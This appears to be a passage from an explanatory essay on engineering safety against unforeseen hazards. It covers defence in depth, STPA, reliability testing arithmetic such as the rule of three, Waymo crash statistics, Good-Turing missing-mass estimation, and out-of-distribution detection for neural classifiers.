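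Language models also make similar mistakes to one another outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. In forecasting, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Changing supplier may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

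*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on the definition of independence. If some questions are easy and others hard, two models will tend to succeed and fail together even if neither has influenced the other. The same could be true of the students' programs. This objection matters for explaining the agreement, but much less for using one model to check another. A hard question is a common cause of failure for both models, so the check will tend to fail when it is needed.

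### Layers, safe states and near misses

Defence in depth combines different kinds of protection in layers. At the chemical reactor, the strainer, the spare pump and the automatic shutdown are three layers, and a strong building around the reactor would limit the harm if all three failed. Each layer can deal with a failure that got past the others, whatever caused it.

But one event can defeat several layers. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a separate system to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

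A fail-safe design puts a system into a harmless state when something breaks. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, lists as examples electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers, and the dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go. The switch works whether the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or jumped out. Its designers needed to know only that a stopped train is usually safer than one without a driver.

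The safe state of a system can change with the circumstances. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after it lands but are dangerous in the air, so designers wrote software to keep them locked until sensors detect that the wheels are bearing weight and spinning. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the wheels slid over water on the runway, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end. The designers had treated "locked" as the safe state, but it was unsafe on the wet runway.

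Containment limits the damage after an accident has begun. At Three Mile Island, the reactor building kept in most of the radioactive material, even though Rasmussen's team had left an important cause of the accident out of its calculation. Designers can plan such a building without listing everything that can melt a core, as long as they know what a melting core can do to the building. The NRC's analysts considered burning hydrogen, steam explosions and high pressure, as well as ways radioactive material could bypass the building, such as through a broken tube in a steam generator.

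Near misses can reveal an unlisted cause before it does harm. Each of the ten degraded pumps in the NRC's data, for example, showed that there was a shared cause while the pump could still run. Monitoring near misses only helps if accidents give some warning and somebody acts on it. NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem before one destroyed *Columbia*.

### When a safeguard causes the accident

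Charles Perrow objects that every safeguard is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system. His theory of normal accidents concerns unexpected combinations of small faults. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added a metal plate as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended this argument to nuclear weapons. In 1968 an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. Its crew was there to report whether the base had been attacked if the base's communications failed. Sagan points out that a crash on the base could have cut off both sources of information at once and looked like the attack they were meant to detect. He also argues that people may take less care when they know somebody else is providing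 a backup.

Redundancy can also cause failures in software. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the code that managed the redundancy rather than from the control software itself.

A defender of defence in depth can reply that a safeguard only has to prevent more accidents than it causes. The two pumps in the earlier example fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If the switch that brings in the spare had a fault that stopped both pumps once in 5,000 demands, the total would be about 3 failures in 10,000, still about a third of the rate for a single pump. If the switch stopped both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the plant would be better off without the spare. Simple, separate safeguards should do best in this comparison, because they have fewer ways to interfere. A thick wall around a reactor is unlikely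 to start an accident, while a computer that can override the pumps could do so in many ways.

This reply is sound, and the voting programs support it, since they did better than single programs despite their shared mistakes. It is limited, though, because an engineer can't quantify an interaction she hasn't thought of. She can see the accidents a new safeguard is supposed to prevent, but usually not the ones it might cause, so she is likely to overrate it. Perrow and Sagan therefore give her a good reason to look for interactions before she adds another layer, even if they don't show that layers are useless in general.

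### Starting from unsafe commands

Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such interactions. Most older methods start from components and the ways each can fail, whereas STPA starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what, including people and software, and of the feedback each controller receives, then asks how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways, which are easy to apply to a controller that starts our spare pump.

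| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "start the spare pump" |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The flow stops and the controller does nothing |
| Given when it is dangerous | The pump starts while a technician is repairing it |
| Given too early or too late | The pump starts after the reactor has overheated |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pump stops before the reactor has cooled |

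Finally, the analyst looks for ways in which each unsafe command could come about.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why this helps. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, no component had failed, and the software met its written requirements. A list of component failures would therefore miss this accident, while an STPA table would have an obvious entry for it, "engines shut down too early".

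Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. The four headings come close to covering every way a command can go wrong, much as "runs" and "stops" cover everything a pump can do. But the analyst still has to list the controllers and commands, and then the situations in which a command is dangerous. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts possible explanations into four classes. These classes guide the analyst's search, but she still has to think of the explanations herself, such as the false signals from the unfolding legs.

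The diagram can also leave something out. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every car on a moving ferry does. A ferry operator using STPA would find this problem only if its diagram included other companies' anti-theft devices. STPA therefore still relies on a list, but one of controllers and commands instead of component failures. This is an improvement because the list is usually shorter and easier to check.

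The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found and more. *A system safety approach* (2019) reports that STPA produced more causal scenarios for a radiotherapy system than failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) did. Ossi Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, also says that in some systems STPA has found faults that the older methods overlooked. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from both methods for the same collision avoidance system for cars.

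Counting scenarios is a weak test, because a longer list may still omit the one that matters. Stronger evidence would be analysts finding the cause of an accident they hadn't heard about. Leveson and Thomas say that this has happened, and that only the analysts using STPA found the cause, but their handbook deliberately omits references, so readers can't easily check the claim.

### Margins and safe states for learned components

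*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) examines how engineers' usual protections might apply to a model that has learned from data. It groups these protections into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, for example by filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves on its images. A doctor who can read the model's rules may notice this and remove the mark from the inputs, even if nobody had expected the problem. This works only if the model is simple enough to read and the doctor recognises that the rule is wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue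 that adding an explanation to a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the model doesn't use the explanation to make its predictions.

Safety reserves correspond to the pipe's margin. Let θ stand for something unknown about the conditions in which people will use the model, such as the share of patients who are ill. Let *R*(*h*, θ) be the expected loss of a model *h* under those conditions, and *R\**(θ) the loss of the best model for someone who knew θ. The designer then chooses the *h* that makes the worst shortfall as small as possible:

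$$\min_h \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

If θ runs from 5% to 20%, the model should do reasonably well anywhere in that range. But the designer has to specify the possible values of θ beforehand, and a range of percentages doesn't cover a new disease. A pipe's margin is more general, because many different causes act through pressure, and engineers can measure the pressure at which the pipe bursts. Learned models usually have no single quantity like this.

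Varshney and Alemzadeh accept an input's distance from a classifier's decision boundary, the line where the predicted label changes, as a guide to confidence where there are plenty of training examples. Where there are few or none, the boundary's position depends more on the designer's choice of model than on any data, so an unfamiliar object can lie far from the boundary and still get the wrong label.

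This also weakens the usual form of safe failure, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. A model that declines only near its decision boundary will answer confidently where it has the least training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine rare combinations of inputs, which requires a way to recognise them.

Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and warnings to users, are not part of the model. Varshney adds open data and open-source software, which let outsiders look for hazards that the developers missed. The developers don't have to know what the outsiders will find, but the outsiders need enough time and skill to find a hazard before it causes harm.

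Safe failure is also difficult when there is little time to act. A doctor can look at an X-ray that a model has left unclassified, but nobody can check a car's camera image in the milliseconds before the car has to act. Varshney and Alemzadeh think that at that speed only something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable way, will work. A train can usually stop safely on its track, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

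## What testing can show about unseen hazards

An engineer who can't list every cause of failure can still run the machine and count how often it fails. For example, a flow meter on a cooling-water pump registers every stoppage, whatever its cause, so a long run without a stoppage is evidence about unlisted causes as well as listed ones. The engineer doesn't need a likelihood for "something else" because she is estimating only the total rate of failure.

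Test results reflect only the causes that had a chance to act during the test. For example, a summer without a stoppage is little evidence about whether leaves will block the intake in autumn.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, and the miles are independent of one another. It then drives *n* miles without a fatal crash with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, an engineer needs enough miles that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

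$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an event happens less than once in a thousand trials, testers need about three thousand trials in which it doesn't happen.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

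The 95% means that a car at or above the human death rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safer than a human driver. Suppose 95 of every 100 designs had exactly the human death rate and the other five never killed anyone. About five of the 95 would pass by luck, along with the five good ones, so roughly half of the designs that passed would be no safer than a human driver.

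The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths during the test. Allowing one death raises it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate near the human rate to within 20% would require about 96 observed deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. More common harms take far less driving to test. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives about 4 million miles.

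### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation has stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires three times that much testing without a failure.

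In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli work through an even stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

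Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to the record of an experimental program, which failed on less than 0.1% of inputs after its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

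Littlewood and Strigini explain why such progress slows down. Faults that often cause failures tend to appear early, so testers remove them first and are left with faults that seldom cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in about 5,000 years of execution.

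They also give a simple formula for someone who starts with no information about a program's failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000.

### Adding what engineers already believe

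Littlewood and Strigini accept that an engineer usually knows something before testing starts, but they show that a short test adds little support to an extreme claim. If she tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours, she must have more or less believed that claim at the start. A good track record doesn't justify such a belief either. If a company's method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and she had no prior knowledge of it, their formula gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the next project will succeed.

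Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend. It then uses the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs and lead to the most pessimistic conclusion. The method grew out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which argues that claims about software will continue to need expert judgement.

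Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that her car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, and has no firm belief about the remaining 10%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% sits just above the human death rate *p*, where a bad car is hardest to expose. The odds in favour of the car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, because a good car is a little more likely to complete it. If *ε* is one hundredth of *p*, the distance needed is

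$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\varepsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

If she starts with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the answer rises to 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two answers.

Most of the confidence in the first calculation comes from the initial 90%, so its source matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Verification is a good source of confidence about the hazards the engineers checked, but it doesn't cover hazards missing from their list. If a hazard is missing, the 90% is too high.

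If one person dies, the distance required by the same formula rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the worst case that the engineer's beliefs allow, a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death strongly suggests that the car didn't meet it.

Zhao and colleagues also consider moving the car to another city after 69 million clean miles. If the engineer is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, she needs another 19 million clean miles there. If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million.

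### Shorter tests

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce the driving needed for such claims. It starts from an example in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three. In the version the paper adopts, a car fails the test if a failure occurs before the end, and testers may not drive further to make up for it. If they could keep extending the test after a failure, more than 5% of bad cars would eventually pass.

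One of the ten methods splits a failure into a trigger and a response. Suppose a car meets an obstacle once every 100 miles and overlooks one obstacle in a million. It then overlooks one every 100 million miles. Testers can check the one-in-a-million figure with 3 million recorded obstacles instead of 300 million miles of driving. But this covers only failures that begin with an obstacle, and someone has to decide what counts as one, so the method needs less testing partly because testers again assume a closed list of hazards.

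Simulations and test tracks share a limit, which Koopman (2018) describes in *Software Risk and Autonomy*: each "Only tests things you have thought of!" Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace driving on real roads, though they describe their ratings as subjective.

### Few common surprises or many rare ones

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also asks what a developer gains by fixing every problem that testing reveals. He imagines testing a car for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He compares two scenarios in which the car initially encounters one unsafe surprise every million miles.

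| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average sightings of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds the test reveals | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those | almost unlimited | 1.01 million |

With 100 kinds of surprise, the test leaves the car almost free of them, but with 100,000 kinds, the developer fixes about a thousand problems and the car is hardly safer than before. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that repeatedly driving, finding failures and fixing them may never make a car acceptably safe if surprises have a "heavy tail", in which rare kinds together make up much of the total. In that case, the car would also have to recognize when it had met something new and respond safely.

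The comparison assumes that every fix works and handles exactly one kind of surprise. But a fix can introduce a new fault. It can also help with similar cases, since a car that has learned to avoid a loose horse may also avoid a loose cow. Even if every fix handled ten kinds, the fixes made during the test would cover only about a tenth of the 100,000 kinds, and the car would still meet a surprise every 1.1 million miles.

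A heavy tail limits how much developers can lower the rate of surprises by fixing the ones they find, but testing can still measure that rate. With or without a heavy tail, a billion miles on an unmodified car would correctly show one surprise per million miles. A developer whose car already has an acceptably low total rate doesn't need to know how many kinds of surprise contribute to it.

A developer whose car isn't yet safe enough does need to know whether surprises come from a few kinds or many, and can find out by tracking how often they occur. If there are 100 kinds and each is fixed as soon as it appears, the rate falls by 63% over the first 100 million miles, compared with 0.1% if there are 100,000 kinds. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman recommends tracking this rate. He counts only events that reveal a gap in the car's requirements or in the description of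 its surroundings, and excludes ordinary programming errors. The rate is informative only if people look for surprises, including harmless ones, because dismissing near misses makes the recorded rate too low.

### Kinds seen exactly once

Good-Turing estimation makes this more precise. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has yet observed. If *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

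$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an engineer logs 10,000 objects that a test car meets, and 40 kinds, such as unicycles and loose horses, appear only once each. The missing mass is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so roughly one in 250 further objects will be of a new kind.

To see why, imagine removing one object from the log and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. Its kind will be missing only for the 40 singletons, so if the engineer repeats this for each object, 40 out of 10,000 look new. The next object the car meets is in almost the same situation as the one she removed.

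Good-Turing estimation can also distinguish Koopman's two worlds. After a billion miles with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind has appeared several times, and practically none has appeared exactly once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 have appeared exactly once. That gives an estimate of 0.99 new surprises per million miles, which matches the true rate at which unseen kinds occur. This estimate requires the developer to keep logging loose horses after the car has learned to avoid them. If she records only failures, a successful fix keeps repeats out of the log, and every kind appears to have occurred only once.

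The estimate can be zero even when the list is incomplete. If no kind appears exactly once in 10,000 observations, the formula gives zero, but a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 objects would still have had a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

The estimate also depends on how the engineer sorts objects into kinds. If she logs every horse, cow and dog as "animal", she will have fewer singletons. If she uses kinds as narrow as "brown horse with rider at dusk", nearly every object will be a singleton, and the estimated missing mass will approach 100%. Neither figure is wrong, but the kinds are useful only if they separate objects the car handles differently, and she may not know how the car handles an object until it encounters one.

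In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to situations that appear in the data too rarely for a model to learn them. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all situations seen fewer than τ times, so with τ = 1 it is the ordinary missing mass. They applied it to wearable motion-sensor recordings of everyday activities and to 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. With τ = 5, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% in both domains and conclude that poor coverage is a general problem in machine learning.

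The data support a weaker conclusion. If 95% of the 275 admissions had rare codes, only about 14 had a code that appeared at least five times, so at most two codes were that common. This mainly shows that 275 patients are too few for such a detailed list of diagnoses. The sensor result also came from dividing the data more finely than the rest of the paper does. In one public dataset of 1,533 recordings, Pal and colleagues added categories for tilt and intensity, which raised the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78. The blind-spot mass rose even though the recordings were the same.

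The paper presents the Good-Turing formula, but its results use each situation's share of the observations as its probability. A situation that never appeared therefore has a probability of zero, as in a closed model, so the blind-spot mass is always zero when τ = 1.

Missing mass measures how often new things will turn up, but not how much harm they will do. The next 40 new kinds of object might all be harmless, such as unusual hats, or one might be an open manhole. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its risk, and in their example a fall gets five times the weight of walking. These weights help engineers decide where to collect more data on known situations. But engineers can't weight a situation that isn't on their list, so they still need some protection that limits the harm whatever appears.

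### Updates, new streets and incomplete records

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the test. The engineer has to test the car on a representative sample of the roads, weather and traffic it will meet, and the world and the software must then stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. In a later message with the same title, Chambers (2025) says that changing a single line of code invalidates the claim. He cites a faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare that took down a large part of the web in 2019.

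Strigini, whom Chambers quotes, agrees that these assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on overconfidence. If a company hasn't driven enough miles to support its claim even when every mile counts in full, it certainly can't support the claim when some miles count for less. This is a convincing way to reject claims, but it doesn't show how much credit to give miles driven before an update. Chambers's rule of giving them no credit seems too strict for a minor change, such as one to the seat heating, and it would make past experience useless as evidence for any product that its makers continue to improve.

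The engineer also has to recognise a failure when one happens, which can be difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper also shows that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if they use logs that record only "failure" instead of logs that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers.

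### 271 million driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles now looks achievable. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the robotaxi company Waymo's total at 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with more than 4,000 vehicles now in service. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million miles every quarter. At that pace, it drives 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, compared with the 12.5 years that 100 cars would need.

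Derek Jones, another engineer in the mailing-list discussion, called the assumption of 100 cars silly for this reason. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before it goes into mass operation. A large fleet can drive the required miles, but doing so exposes the public to the risk being measured.

Waymo doesn't pass the 275-million-mile test, because the test allows no deaths. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one, according to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's service in Phoenix. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him and drove off. A fair comparison has to count this death, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of fault, though it is hard to blame the Waymo car for it. If there are no other deaths, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to pass, which it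 would reach in spring 2027 at its present pace. Clubic reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. It also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Clubic, although in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did. These figures count crashes from every cause, including any that Waymo's engineers never listed.

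Waymo's crash results apply to the places where its cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it practically never snows in the cities Waymo used for its own comparison, which also leaves out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, so the test conditions also changed.

Some hazards also depend more on elapsed time than on mileage. A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it doesn't make an earthquake or a citywide power cut happen sooner. Such an event could affect every car in the city at once. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a particular citywide emergency would show only that it happens less often than about once every two years, however many cars were on the road.

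## Classifiers with a fixed list of answers

The camera in Gansch and Adee's example relied on a classifier whose only classes were cars and pedestrians. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The standard way of building one makes a closed-world assumption twice. The network's last step divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes, and its training prepares it only for inputs from the same source as the training examples.

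### A horse labelled "pedestrian"

For each image, the network computes a raw score for every class, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the scores for *K* classes, the probability of class *c* is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a horse walks in front of a camera whose classifier lists only "pedestrian" and "car", and the classifier gives it a score of 1 for "pedestrian" and −2 for "car". Since *e*¹ is about 2.72 and *e*⁻² is about 0.14, the probability of "pedestrian" is 2.72/(2.72 + 0.14), or about 0.95. The probability is high even though the horse looks only slightly like a pedestrian, because it looks even less like a car and the formula has no third option.

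A clear picture of a real pedestrian might score 9 for pedestrian and 6 for car. Softmax again gives 0.95, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3 in both cases. The 0.95 therefore compares only the listed explanations, as the technician compared the seal with the bearing. It rates "pedestrian" relative to "car" and does not show whether the object is either one.

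The probability can be even higher for unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, common components that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, the scores are linear functions of the input. If someone multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing unless their rates are identical. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, a gap of 6 gives 0.998, and a gap of 12 gives 0.999994. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any starting input, the probability of some class approaches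 1 as the input is scaled up.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness is limited. But it supports Varshney and Alemzadeh's warning about models that decline to answer only when their confidence is low, since some inputs far from all the training data get very high probabilities. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, which bases its scores on the distance to stored training examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

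### The same source as before

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its average error on the training examples. This average is a good guide to later performance only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that the success of such training depends on this assumption.

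The usual test relies on the same assumption. Developers set aside a random part of their collection and measure the network's accuracy on it. If the collection has no photographs of horses, neither does the part set aside, so 99% accuracy is no evidence of how the network handles horses.

An input can break this assumption even when its class is on the list. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary network that labelled a photograph of a pug as a swing, with a probability of about 95%. The photograph came from a collection of images that researchers had picked for fooling classifiers. The network already had a class for pugs, so a longer list would not have helped, whereas the list for the car's camera has no correct answer for the horse.

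### Open-set recognition

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined classification in which "none of these" is a valid answer. The paper pointed out that the support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates two classes with a flat boundary and assigns everything on one side to the same class, however far away it is. In the paper's example, a classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds also labels a raccoon "dog", because the raccoon is on the dogs' side of the boundary.

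They call the region far from any training example open space, and define open-space risk as the share of a class's territory that lies there:

$$R_O = \frac{\text{size of the open space labelled as the class}}{\text{size of all the space labelled as the class}}$$

For example, suppose a classifier uses only height, and the pedestrians in its training data were between 1 and 2 metres tall. If it labels everything from 1 to 10 metres "pedestrian", 8 of those 9 metres are open space, and the open-space risk is 0.89. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary on the far side of the class. A cut-off at 2.5 metres would reduce the risk to 0.5/1.5, or one third. A cut-off at 2 metres would reduce it to zero, but the classifier would reject anyone taller. The method therefore minimises a weighted sum of the open-space risk and the error on the training data.

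This definition allows overconfidence to be penalised without examples of the unknown classes. But it doesn't account for how often anything appears in the space it measures, and the result depends on how much space one includes. If the heights went up to 100 metres, the original risk would be 0.99. A horse 1.6 metres tall would also pass both cut-offs, so the classifier needs other measurements to tell it from a pedestrian.

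Scheirer and colleagues also propose a measure of how open a task is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{test classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system must identify. If a system is trained on two classes, has the same two as targets, and is tested on 20 kinds of object, openness is 57%. With 200 kinds it is 86%. Researchers can calculate openness for an experiment because they choose the test classes, but nobody can count the kinds of object on a real road.

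Later methods add a class for unknown inputs. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, OpenMax, which takes part of the scores of the most likely known classes and assigns it to an extra "class zero". This class is a catch-all within the classifier, and a formula fitted to the known classes determines its probability.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

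A related approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in source or kind from the training data. The detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects those that score below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which requires no extra computation. It can't separate the horse from the pedestrian in the example above, since both get 0.95. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, before applying softmax doesn't help either. With a temperature of 10, both images get 0.57.

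The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. With a temperature *T*, it is

$$E = T \log\left(e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}\right)$$

With *T* = 1, the pedestrian gets 9.05 and the horse 1.05, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores, but Hein and colleagues proved that inputs far from the training data can produce very high ones.

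Other detectors ignore the final scores and use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before them. The Mahalanobis method records the average features *μ*_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. For a new input with features *x*, it calculates the distance to the nearest class average:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(x-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu_c)}$$

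The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little. This method assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour method avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to, say, the tenth-closest training example. Both methods fail if the network computes nearly the same features for a horse as for a pedestrian, which can happen because training never required it to tell them apart.

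An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting settings. Suppose five networks give the horse probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for "pedestrian". The average is 0.51, and the disagreement is a reason to reject the input. According to Manchingal and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well, but the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of networks. Ensembles also depend on the networks making different mistakes. Five networks that learned from the same pictures may all label the horse a pedestrian, just as the separately written programs shared their errors.

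### Results on far and near unknowns

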